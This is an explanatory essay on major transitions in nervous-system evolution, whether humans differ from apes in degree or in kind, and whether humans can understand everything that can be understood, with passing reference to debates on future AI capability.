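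Suppose ten parts of a body need to exchange signals. Connecting every pair takes 45 links, and an eleventh part would need ten more. If all the signals go through a hub, ten links are enough, and an eleventh part needs only one more. Needing fewer links is a reason to centralise that is independent of blocking and cross-modal recall.

Recurrence can save space in a similar way. A network that sends a signal through the same layer ten times can do work that might otherwise take ten layers, and selection could favour the loop simply because it is smaller. But once the loop exists, the brain can use more passes on a hard problem and fewer on an easy one. A one-way network would have to grow extra layers for the hard problem and supply them with energy all the time.

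The first animals with such a loop may have behaved exactly like their parents. The new abilities would have evolved in their descendants, perhaps much later, so this explanation doesn't require selection for future benefits. Once those descendants depended on abilities that the old structure couldn't easily support, they were unlikely to return to it.

The savings also come with disadvantages. Damage to a central brain can be catastrophic, unlike damage to part of a nerve net, and recurrent networks are harder to train. Whether a new architecture is worth having depends on how the animal lives.

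### Other ways of counting

Most earlier accounts define transitions by what an animal can do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "tower of generate and test", as Barron and colleagues summarise it, has four kinds of creature, which would each deal with a poisonous berry differently. *Darwinian* creatures adapt only by natural selection, so those born with a taste for the berry die and the others leave offspring. *Skinnerian* creatures learn from rewards and punishments, so one that eats a berry and feels ill avoids them afterwards. *Popperian* creatures have an internal model of the world and can reject the idea of eating the berry without trying it. *Gregorian* creatures add language and social modelling, so they can ask someone whether the berry is safe.

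*Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition* (Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2021) defines a cognitive system as one that can learn, and identifies five major transitions in learning. Saberi thinks these transitions correspond roughly to the five architectures.

| Barron and colleagues: structure | Ginsburg and Jablonka: learning |
|---|---|
| Decentralised | Learning in the first animals with neurons |
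| Centralised | Limited associative learning |
| Recurrent | Unlimited associative learning |
| Laminated | Imagination: planning by choosing among virtual events |
| Reflective | Symbols and cultural learning |

An animal with limited associative learning can connect a simple stimulus with a response. One with unlimited associative learning can learn about combinations of stimuli, such as a particular colour together with a particular smell. It can also link events separated in time and build on what it has already learned.

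The rows don't match perfectly. Ginsburg and Jablonka associate the second transition with a central brain, but sea anemones can learn associations without one. Ginsburg and Jablonka accept that transitions always have grey areas around them. Barron and colleagues say their list doesn't map easily onto the others, because a change in structure is a different sort of event from a change in ability.

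The two teams also disagree about what drove the changes. According to Saberi, Ginsburg and Jablonka think better learning came first. Animals try things out and keep what works, their developing brains adjust, and genetic changes that make the new way of learning more reliable spread afterwards. This account risks explaining an early change in the brain by benefits that arrived much later. Saberi replies that it needs no foresight if crude versions of the new learning already helped the animals that had them. Saberi therefore regards the two accounts as complementary, with efficiency mattering more in some transitions and learning in others. This is plausible, but nobody yet knows how much each contributed to any particular transition.

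*Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (Nejad Kourki, 2025) avoids disputes about what counts as cognition by tracing coordination, or how the parts of a body adjust to one another. Sponges have no nerves, but their cells pass chemical signals to their neighbours, which lets the whole body contract in a slow "sneeze". Nejad Kourki calls the emergence of this collective coordination "transition zero". Later, some cells specialised in coordinating the others, as neurons and hormone-producing cells do. Later still, these specialised cells joined into nerve cords, glands and brains.

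These last two stages correspond closely to the decentralised and centralised architectures, but the two structural approaches diverge on the later transitions, from which we would learn most about minds like ours. Nejad Kourki measures structure by new levels of organisation, such as tissues and organs, and finds that recurrence, lamination and reflection correspond to these only loosely at best. The approaches also classify some animals differently. Barron and colleagues use a flatworm to illustrate centralisation, while Nejad Kourki puts flatworms among the animals whose nervous systems lack much integration.

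Advanced cognition can also be explained without transitions. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, argue that complex abilities need to be explained by gradual selection on simpler mechanisms. Their main candidate is chunking, in which a brain combines elements into larger units, as when a reader recognizes a familiar word without spelling it out. They think evolution could produce both diverse and advanced abilities by fine-tuning this process to an animal's surroundings.

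Barron and colleagues could accept much of this, as long as a few of the small changes affected what later changes could achieve. Two lineages might be fine-tuned equally gradually and end up with very different abilities because only one of them had loops in its brain to tune.

### Is the ladder real?

Barron and colleagues complain that some proposals are centred on humans, treating symbolic language or the ability to share intentions as the great divide. *Communication for collaborative computation* adopts this viewpoint on purpose. It looks for the defining mark of the human transition by asking when we can be certain that our ancestors had completed it. That is a reasonable way to study human origins, but anyone who starts from humans will naturally single out human traits, and starting from another animal, such as the octopus, might give a different list of transitions.

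Although the five architectures also end with humans, Barron and colleagues call their transitions "cumulative but not progressive". Each builds on earlier ones, but they see the result as a branching tree, not a stack with people on top. Nematodes can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal. Honeybees learn to navigate after a few short flights, and a small animal with a short life would get little benefit from a much more flexible brain.

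A complex brain doesn't make an animal better adapted, which undermines the idea that evolution is heading towards intelligence. But this leaves open whether some minds are on a higher level than others, because being well adapted is different from being able to do more kinds of things. A nematode and a physicist may be equally well suited to their ways of life, but only the physicist can work out the age of the Sun.

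The lack of direct evidence is a more serious problem. Brains don't fossilise, so biologists mostly have to compare living animals. A modern hydra is our distant cousin, not our ancestor, and its lineage has been evolving for as long as ours. Barron and colleagues say they offer "how possibly" explanations, which show how a transition could have happened and suggest hypotheses to test. The argument from efficiency answers the objection that jumps would need foresight, but it doesn't establish that efficiency was the actual cause, or that there were five transitions. Barron and colleagues claim only that there were at least five, and say that many other structural changes might qualify.

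### The odds of another

If even some of these transitions are real, a further one would have precedents. It is much harder to say how often to expect one. Dividing the length of animal history by the number of transitions would give an average interval, but researchers count the transitions differently.

Repeated evolution is better evidence of how likely a change was. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times, so they can't be very hard to evolve. Nervous systems may have evolved at least twice, and Nejad Kourki thinks that integrated ones arose independently in the jellyfish group and in the group that includes worms, insects and vertebrates. Barron and colleagues find lamination both in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives. The common ancestor of these groups was probably a simple worm-like animal, so lamination probably evolved separately in each. These changes don't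 look like flukes. But humans are the only example Barron and colleagues give of a reflective brain, and we can infer very little from one case about how likely such brains are to evolve.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that minds like ours usually take far longer to evolve than a star like the Sun lasts, and that humans were a lucky exception. Humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly ten billion years. If such minds usually evolved in far less time than that, he reasoned, we should have appeared much earlier. If they usually took about five billion years, it would be an unlikely coincidence that evolution and the life of a star run on such similar timescales.

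In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for the delay. The Earth's surface may have been unsuitable at first for complex cells and animals, and each step may have followed fairly predictably once conditions allowed it. They also discuss the possibility that a trait looks unique only because every other lineage that had it has died out. They don't claim to have refuted Carter, but as long as both explanations are viable, we can't use the past to estimate how long another transition would take.

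Lineages also don't always evolve more complex nervous systems. Placozoans are microscopic flat animals that creep over surfaces and digest what they find there. They have no neurons. If they are the closest relatives of the jellyfish group, as some evidence suggests, their ancestors probably had neurons and lost them.

Even a new architecture wouldn't guarantee a more intelligent mind. Barron and colleagues note that ordinary computers already have the basic feature of a reflective architecture, because they store their programs in memory and can modify them. Computers had this feature for decades without showing anything like human intelligence. A structure can make an ability possible, but further evolution, learning or design has to produce it. Engineers have an advantage over natural selection because they can build a structure for what it might do later, even if it is useless at first.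 But they would have to work out which structure to build, and they can't infer from the five earlier transitions what a sixth would look like.

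## Do humans differ from other apes in degree or in kind?

Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor perhaps six or seven million years ago, recently by evolutionary standards. Yet humans now build particle accelerators, while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. People who expect future minds to reach a higher level often start from this comparison because it seems to show that a modest change in a brain can greatly change an animal's abilities.

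Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that the difference between human and animal minds is "one of degree and not of kind". The phrase covers both whether humans have abilities that other apes lack altogether and whether the human brain needed a new mechanism to produce them. Humans could have new abilities without a new mechanism if more of an existing one is enough to produce them.

### Relations between relations

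In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that Darwin was wrong to think humans differ from other animals only in degree. They accept that many animals learn about relations they can perceive, but they think only humans reason systematically about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child can understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

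Some animals pass tests that seem to require comparing one relation with another. In one test, the animal sees a sample pair and chooses between two other pairs. If the sample is AA, the right choice is BB, not CD, and if the sample is EF, it is GH, not JJ. Chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla have passed this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with more items in each set.

Penn and colleagues think the animals judge how much variety each set contains, which doesn't require a concept of sameness. Information theory measures variety as entropy. A set of identical icons has an entropy of 0 bits, sixteen different icons have 4 bits, and two different icons have only 1 bit. An animal that compares amounts of variety should therefore have trouble telling two different icons from two identical ones. Two baboons learned the task with sixteen icons. When the experimenters cut the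 sample to two, the baboons fell to chance on the "different" trials but did as well as before on the "same" trials. The change hardly affected two human subjects. The baboons' results fit this explanation well, but they come from very few animals.

Baboons also have trouble applying "same" to a new task. In another experiment, they learned to judge whether two objects looked the same and to sort objects into food and non-food. They then had to judge whether two objects belonged to the same category. They needed an average of 14,576 more trials to get 80% right on new pairs.

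The best evidence of analogy in an animal comes from a chimpanzee called Sarah. In 1981, researchers reported that she recognised that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. She also seemed to understand analogies between geometric shapes, but later tests showed that she was just counting the differences within each pair. She therefore treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and fill. By 2008, nobody had replicated her success with everyday objects.

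These failures may partly reflect how the animals grew up, so they may not be permanent. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, points out that nobody yet knows which early experiences prepare children for relational thought, and suggests that animals might do better if they had the same experiences.

*Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) attributes the apparent gap between humans and other apes to extinction. If Neanderthals and our other close relatives had survived, we might see a series of minds between those of chimpanzees and our own. Chimpanzees would be just as far from us, but we could see that the gap could be crossed in small steps.

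Penn and colleagues agree that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps. They describe the human difference as one of degree, in how closely a mind approximates a "physical symbol system", which combines symbols according to rules, much as algebra does. In a reply to critics, they concluded that their view was closer to Darwin's than the views of many of their contemporaries (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008). Their claim is about what living minds can do, and it doesn't require a sudden mutation.

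### Is language the difference?

Language is the most obvious candidate for a uniquely human ability, and some linguists think its essential part is recursion, in which a rule applies to its own output. "It is raining" can go inside "Mary thinks that it is raining", which can go inside a longer sentence, and so on. In 2002, Marc Hauser and colleagues proposed that recursion might be the only part of the language faculty unique to humans.

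Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, doubt that recursion separates humans from other animals so cleanly. People can barely understand "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of embedding. Other animals also have some success with hierarchical patterns. In one experiment, people and macaques learned sequences of symbols that fitted either a hierarchical rule or a simpler rule about order. People tended to apply the hierarchical rule to new sequences, while macaques did so only after extra training. Crows and their relatives do at least as well as macaques on the same task.

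Penn and colleagues object that too many other abilities are also uniquely human. They describe a man with brain damage who could not produce or understand sentences and had lost words such as "belief" and "want". He still looked after his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and about other people's minds. Learning a language before his injury may have reshaped his brain in lasting ways, but they ask why it would do this only to human brains.

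Researchers have spent decades trying to teach language to apes, which is close to testing comprehension as described earlier, by whether a mind can learn an idea from a good teacher. In one project, a child and a bonobo both learned from the age of three months to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand speech. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced, and could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". But he struggled with requests for two things at once, such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly".

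Humans seem to differ from other apes in kind, at least in what they can learn. No other ape has come close to learning geometry or reading a novel, even with very patient teaching. Other apes' partial successes are harder to interpret. They might be the first steps of an ability that needs more brainpower than a bonobo has, or they might come from a different mechanism that gives similar results on easy problems.

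### Twice as many neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, rather than one with a new part that explains how humans differ from other apes. Her laboratory developed a method that turns brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, which researchers can count more easily than cells in intact tissue.

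Neuron counts showed that brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons. A rodent species with ten times as many neurons as another has a brain about 35 times as large, while the same increase among primates comes with a brain only about ten or eleven times as large. A large primate brain therefore has far more neurons than a rodent brain of the same size would. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, as many as expected for a primate brain of its size.

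The differences are clearest in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives figures for elephants and apes, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the human average.

| Species | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 8 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | about 9 billion |
| Human | about 16 billion |

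An elephant's brain is two or three times as heavy as a human's, but its cortex has about a third as many neurons. Humans have roughly twice as many cortical neurons as the other great apes. According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, the human cortex has the same layers and proportions of cell types as theirs. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation that prolonged growth before birth may have contributed to the larger human brain.

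One possible exception is the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats old estimates that it makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. A more recent comparison, reported in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, found that humans and seven other primates all have about 8% of their cortical neurons there. But none of the seven was an ape, so it doesn't settle whether humans differ from chimpanzees in this respect.

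The number of neurons probably can't fully explain how humans differ from other apes. In three studies, the average number of neurons in the human cortex ranged from 10.2 to 21 billion, and in each study some people had about twice as many as others. That twofold difference is as large as the average difference between humans and chimpanzees, yet presumably all of these people could talk and understand analogies. Some of the variation may come from counting errors. The figure of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain is also disputed. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) asks whether anyone really knows the number, while *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defends the figure.

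### How more could become different

Cantlon and Piantadosi explain how a larger version of the same brain could have new abilities. They propose that humans have greater information capacity, meaning human brains can store more information and pass more of it between systems such as memory, attention and learning in a given time. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human intelligence to a single special adaptation.

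Their theory predicts that humans should have an advantage even on tasks that don't involve language or social life. In one such task, the subject has to find food under whichever of three wooden objects is the odd one out. Six-year-old children took an average of 96 trials to reach 90% accuracy, and children aged three to five took 203. Chimpanzees took 2,208 and monkeys 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800. Because the objects are arbitrary, it is hard to see how an adaptation for language or social life would help directly.

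A larger memory can also reveal patterns that a smaller one can't. Someone who sees only AB or ABA has no reason to think that the pair is repeating. The repetition first appears in ABAB, which has four items. An analogy also has four items, as in "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar". A learner who can hold only three items in memory at once might see thousands of examples and never find the rule.

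Cantlon and Piantadosi support this with a result from the theory of computation. A computer whose memory grows more slowly than log(log(*n*)), where *n* is the length of its input, has the same limits as a finite automaton, such as the bracket checker described earlier. With more memory, it can handle patterns that a finite automaton cannot. This proves that a difference in amount can produce a difference in kind, but not that our ancestors crossed such a threshold.

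The evidence on ape memory also makes the four-item explanation look too simple. Chimpanzees practised for a year at a task in which numerals flash on a screen and the player then touches their locations in order. They scored 65% with six numerals, against 80% for humans, but were generally within the human range with five. A chimpanzee that can remember five locations should be able to hold the four parts of an analogy. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that relating four things takes more capacity than remembering them. That is plausible, but it makes capacity harder to measure. They acknowledge that measuring it directly is difficult and that causal tests are still needed.

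They also disagree with Penn and colleagues about whether symbols help apes to reason. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" do better at matching relations, perhaps because a token represents a whole pair as one item and leaves more room in memory. Penn and colleagues think this matching test can't show an understanding of relations, and found no evidence that training with symbols improves true analogies. A good test would give these chimpanzees analogies like the padlock and key, but with new objects. Clear success would favour the capacity theory.

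### Toddlers against apes

Neither theory deals much with other people, who teach us most of what we know. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, human children are born with special skills for learning from others, and gain most of their other advantages through that learning. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but hadn't been to school.

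In the physical tasks, participants had to follow a reward as its hiding place moved, compare quantities, or use a stick to reach something. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following someone's gaze, and understanding what a person was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes by a similar amount in both.

| Correct trials | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
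|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks. Chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using the stick, and the children were better at judging causes before they acted. On the social tasks, the children got about twice as many trials right as either group of apes. The percentages aren't exact measures of ability, because participants could guess on some tasks and not others.

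The comparison may have been unfair to the apes, even though they had grown up around people, because a human ran every test and only the children were reading the intentions of their own species. The chimpanzees also averaged ten years old, so the tie on physical tasks was between toddlers and much older animals. The children could still have shown a general advantage in learning a few years later. But their large lead on social tasks counts against a claim that Cantlon and Piantadosi repeat, that an ape can do anything a child can do until about the age of three.

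Michael Tomasello, one of the researchers on the study, thinks cooperation came first. According to Discover's *The Long Journey to Complex Thought*, early humans began to forage together in small groups and used gestures such as pointing to direct one another's attention, and larger groups came later. Tomasello and a colleague have also claimed that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes.

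Penn and colleagues think this overstates the role of culture. Deaf children without access to a sign language have invented gestural languages with grammatical structure, and no ape has done that even with years of teaching. However, those children did not grow up in isolation, since they had people to communicate with.

Joseph Henrich, a biological anthropologist, argues in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities across generations. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) likewise attributes achievements such as vaccines and air travel to this sharing rather than to raw brainpower.

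A simple model shows how much the quality of learning can matter. Suppose a group invents one useful technique in each generation and forgets some fraction of those it already has. After the first generation, it has one technique whatever that fraction is. If it forgets half each generation, it will never have more than two. If it forgets 1%, it will eventually have about 100, but it will take about 230 generations to reach 90, or nearly 6,000 years at 25 years per generation.

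In real history, the delay was even longer. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, but writing is only about 5,000 years old and modern science a few centuries old. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding presumes that early humans had roughly the same potential as we do to learn language, science and mathematics, but no culture that could teach them. Nobody can test this, and human brains have probably changed somewhat since then. Still, biological changes in the last few centuries are very unlikely to explain why people can now build aircraft, so a human brain clearly isn't sufficient for technology, though it may be necessary.

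### Could it happen again?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, infers from human evolution that small improvements to a mind can greatly increase what it can do. The human brain is built much like a chimpanzee's, and evolution had little time to redesign it, yet humans can do vastly more than chimpanzees. If he is right, another modest improvement might produce a mind far more capable than ours.

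The neuron counts and the capacity theory support this inference best. They suggest that evolution roughly doubled the cortical neurons of an ape without redesigning the cortex, and that this might have been enough to make new kinds of learning possible. But brains use a lot of energy, so doubling the neurons greatly increased the energy they needed. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could get that energy only after they learned to cook. By her account, scarce food limits the brains of other apes, so the jump may have come when cooking removed that limit. If so, further gains would depend on how much energy the next doubling requires.

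The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues instead that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution wasn't selecting them for it. Suppose a company spends ten years making its bicycles faster and then starts to design them for cargo. The load they can carry may increase tenfold in a year because nobody had tried to increase it before, but another year of work won't necessarily do the same. Christiano argues that if engineers select machines for useful abilities from the start, progress should look smoother than it did in our ancestors.

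Herrmann and colleagues' results fit Christiano's explanation well, because the children's advantage was concentrated in the skills they need to acquire a culture. The trials with wooden blocks fit it less well, since learning faster would presumably help a wild chimpanzee too. Neither result can show directly what evolution selected for. The long delay before modern technology is evidence against attributing the whole gap between chimpanzees and modern engineers to better brains, since much of it came from accumulated knowledge. However, a new mind could start with that knowledge instead of waiting 300,000 years for it to accumulate.

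Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about pace. Humans can do things that chimpanzees can't, and even if Christiano is right, a gradual process could produce another difference as large. Vinding doubts this because he thinks symbolic language and cumulative technology were "zero-to-one" steps, which a species can take only once. People already have physics, economics and evolutionary theory, so they can understand a superior mind in a way that a chimpanzee can't understand us. For example, we know that the speed of light would limit communication within a galaxy-sized computer, however clever it was.

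Penn and colleagues' evidence supports this part of Vinding's argument. If humans can reason about relations of any kind, and other animals can't, there may be no comparable ability left to gain. The physicist David Deutsch goes further, claiming that humans have already crossed the final threshold. But knowing the general limits on a mind is much easier than understanding what it does. Someone can know that a chess computer must obey the rules, and even how it searches for moves, without understanding why it has just given up its queen.

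Vinding also uses chess to argue that the human range is wide. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a beginner scores about 300, the highest human rating is 2882, and a perfect machine would score about 3600, according to estimates he cites. The best human is much closer to a perfect player than to a beginner. But science has no obvious equivalent to the ceiling in chess, where even a perfect player can at most win every game and may only draw against a strong opponent.

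The capacity theory supports the opposite conclusion from Vinding's. If an animal that can hold only three items in memory misses every pattern that needs four, then humans should miss some patterns too, and Cantlon and Piantadosi say that some rules are too long or complex for people to comprehend. A mind with a much larger capacity might see such a rule as easily as we see the repetition in ABAB. This leaves open whether people could still work out the rule slowly, with enough paper. Comparisons with chimpanzees can't answer that question, because chimpanzees don't use paper.

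## Can humans already understand anything that can be understood?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans can already understand anything that can be understood. People can store far more on paper than any brain can hold, and they can use computers for speed. Deutsch thinks these tools remove the only advantages another mind could have over ours. If he is right, no future mind could be superior to ours in kind, because people could learn all of its ideas.

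Deutsch was replying to Martin Rees's suggestion that humans may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, Rees adds that people may first reach the limits of their understanding with very complex systems, such as their own brains.

### Deutsch's argument

The argument starts from physics. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch says that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that physical objects do, in as much detail as anyone likes. Brains are physical objects, so a computer could emulate a brain.

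A computer is universal if it can carry out any computation by combining its basic operations, which can be very simple. Multiplication, for example, is repeated addition, and addition only requires looking up sums of single digits and carrying. People can follow rules like these, so they can do whatever any computer does. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity", and he adds that technology can equalise both.

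Deutsch also thinks that explanation is universal. On his view, people understand the world by guessing explanations and criticising them, and any other thinking being would have to do the same. A good explanation accounts for what we observe and is hard to vary, according to *Book Review*, a summary of his ideas. The ancient Greeks blamed winter on the grief of the goddess Demeter while her daughter Persephone was in the underworld. A storyteller could substitute another god with another grievance and account for winter just as well. The modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, is much harder to vary because it requires Australia to have summer while Greece has winter, and a different tilt would give days of the wrong length.

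Deutsch believes humans acquired the ability to understand anything that can be understood in a single jump, and that there is no higher level to jump to. The move from picture signs to an alphabet is similar. Picture signs cover only the words someone has drawn a sign for, but an alphabet can spell every word in the language, including words nobody has invented yet. Another alphabet might be quicker to write, but it couldn't spell more words.

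This leaves Rees with two options. If the superior mind only has more speed and memory, people can catch up with the help of computers. If it can understand things that people couldn't understand even with computers, then part of the world is explicable only to superhumans. Deutsch regards the second option as an appeal to the supernatural, no better than believing in Persephone.

### Running a program and understanding it

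A person with enough paper can follow any program. Alan Turing based his 1936 definition of computation on a human clerk following fixed rules with a pencil. A brain on its own is not strictly universal, because it is finite and, like the ten-state bracket checker, would fail on some long enough input. Paper is finite too, but Deutsch can fairly reply that people can make more when they need it.

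But this kind of universality is very common. A cheap phone has it, apart from its finite memory, and doesn't understand anything it computes. Deutsch agrees that this universality isn't enough for understanding. He wrote in 2012 that research on artificial general intelligence had made no progress in six decades, and by then the world was full of universal computers. His conclusion about understanding must therefore rest on the separate claim that explanation is universal.

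Deutsch's 2012 essay also raises a problem for the step from computing to thinking. He says that once an artificial general intelligence exists, the running program, not the computer, will be the person. If a woman ran that program by hand, she would be doing the computer's job, so by his account the program would do the understanding. She could carry out the steps of any thought the program has, but it doesn't follow that she could think it herself.

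The language models behind today's chatbots illustrate the gap. A language model produces text one fragment at a time, each a short word or part of a longer one. It consists mostly of a list of numbers called parameters. For each fragment, a model that uses all its parameters multiplies each one by another number and adds the result to a running total. A model with a trillion parameters therefore performs about two trillion operations per fragment. A person working nonstop at one operation a second would take about 63,000 years to produce one fragment and nearly 1.6 million years to produce a sentence of 25. Printed at 5,000 to a page, the parameters would fill 200 million pages.

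If all eight billion of us shared the arithmetic equally and passed on our results instantly, each fragment would take 250 seconds and the sentence would take less than two hours. Nobody would need to know what the sentence was about to do their part. We could read the finished sentence and still have no idea why those sums had produced it.

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room is a similar thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and Searle concludes that a program could pass for intelligent without understanding anything. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a common reply, which is that readers tend to imagine the book as a giant table of ready-made answers. Such a table wouldn't understand anything, but it also wouldn't fit in the observable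 universe. A program small enough to exist would need to represent concepts, learn and reason, so perhaps it would understand Chinese. Aaronson doesn't take a side. The objection to Deutsch requires only that the man doesn't learn Chinese, which is true in either case.

Deutsch could answer that the woman with the pencil can do more than follow the steps. She can look for patterns in her results, guess what the program is doing and test her guesses. People have come to understand many complicated things this way. But it works only if she can grasp the explanation once she finds it, and her ability to follow the steps doesn't guarantee that.

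### When more time is not enough

The claim that speed and memory don't matter in principle also needs qualifying. Aaronson says that nearly every problem people want to solve is computable, so the question is which ones a computer can solve in a feasible time. He thinks some differences in quantity are so vast that we have to consider them differences in quality as well. A person can write down a thousand-digit number in a few minutes but could never count to it. A computer that searched for a proof by checking every string of 1,000 bits would run out of time, as would Vinge's dog if it guessed strings of letters.

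The most important factor is how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications, which a person could do in about three hours. Recovering the two numbers from their product by trying every possible divisor could take around 10<sup>100</sup> attempts. Mathematicians know much better methods, but even the fastest known method for ordinary computers becomes impractical as the numbers grow.

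These facts support Rees less than they might seem to. Aaronson points out that the problems complexity theorists call intractable appear to be at least as hard for people as for computers, and a superior mind might find them hard too. If each extra item doubles the length of a search, a mind a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items in the same time.

A better way of looking at a problem can help far more than speed. Suppose someone asks whether 1,001 pigeons can fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. According to Aaronson, the standard logic programs of 2011 would try one arrangement after another, taking a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of holes. A person sees at once that there is one pigeon too many. Another mind might see patterns in our problems that we miss, as those programs missed this one. We could still benefit if it explained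 those patterns to us, so this possibility counts against Deutsch's view only if some patterns can't be taught.

Slow progress can also become permanent failure. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) notes that people may need to solve one problem to preserve the conditions for solving others. For example, a civilisation that needs 500 years to work out how to deflect a comet will never succeed if the comet destroys it in 100.

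Deutsch's answer is that people can use the same technology as the machines, at least up to the physical limits on any computer. But it matters whether the extra capacity is inside the brain or outside it. A fast computer doesn't speed up its user's brain, and a shelf of notebooks doesn't let her consider more ideas at once. Aaronson asks in a footnote whether pencil and paper should count as part of human ability if a computer doesn't, and says it isn't clear what the "unaided" human intellect can do.

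Engineers might one day enlarge a person's brain, or connect it so closely to a computer that the two form a single mind. She might then understand ideas that had been beyond her. Deutsch could count this as a success for his theory, since she would still be a person. But Rees never denied that minds with greater powers could succeed humans, and hers would be one. The disagreement is only interesting if it concerns people with brains like ours and whatever tools they can use.

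### Is the world explicable to everyone?

Deutsch has much less support for the remaining claim, the universality of explanation. Turing was able to prove that universal computing machines are possible because he had an exact definition of a computation. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an explanation, let alone a proof that one kind of mind can create or grasp all explanations.

Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural doesn't show that humans can understand everything that can be understood. A monkey can't understand natural selection, but natural selection isn't supernatural. The world can be orderly and still be too hard for a particular animal to understand. Deutsch would say that monkeys aren't explainers at all, whereas humans are universal explainers. But whether humans are universal explainers is the point in dispute, so he can't assume it in order to dismiss Rees.

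He is right about the narrower point that "it is beyond human understanding" doesn't explain anything, and that a scientist who accepted it as an answer would stop looking for a better one. This is a good reason to act as though a problem can be solved, but it isn't evidence that every problem can be.

Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, by the science writer John Horgan, gives an evolutionary argument for Rees's view. We evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes, so we should expect our understanding to have limits. Horgan thinks quantum mechanics may already be beyond us, since physicists accept it because it works, not because it makes sense. Deutsch says it makes perfect sense if every possible outcome happens in some universe. That is a minority view among physicists, but this doesn't show that the others can't understand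 it, since they may understand it and think it is wrong.

Differences between people are another difficulty. Some students never master calculus, even with good teachers and plenty of time. If universality is all or nothing, either these students lack it or something else is holding them back. Deutsch would probably choose the second answer, because he explains prehistory similarly. Our ancestors went hundreds of thousands of years with almost no innovation, and he blames cultures that suppressed new ideas in childhood rather than inadequate brains. He may be right, but if every failure can be blamed on upbringing, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against universality.

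### Closed minds

The opposite view is that humans, like all other animals, cannot understand certain ideas because of how their minds are built. The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term *cognitive closure* in 1989. A mind is cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey may be able to understand ideas that a rat cannot, and humans may be able to understand ideas that a monkey cannot.

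McGinn applies this to consciousness. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but that human minds cannot grasp that property. If so, consciousness would always look miraculous to us even though it has a natural explanation. Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery* quotes him calling the bond between mind and brain "a mystery that human intelligence will never unravel".

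We understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, as when we explain a clock by its gears. McGinn bases his claim on the conjecture that this is our only method and that conscious states are not combinations of brain parts in this sense. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) reply in *The end of science?* that the conjecture is speculative and has little connection with current cognitive science.

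The linguist Noam Chomsky argues more generally that some questions are mysteries, which have natural answers that humans will never reach, as opposed to problems, which humans are equipped to solve. He attributes science to a "science forming faculty", a set of mental capacities with a definite structure, and considers it a truism that such a faculty has limits. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) accepts that biology constrains science but argues that philosophers are too quick to conclude from this that some things are beyond human understanding. Human legs also constrain how people travel, yet people have reached the Moon by building spacecraft.

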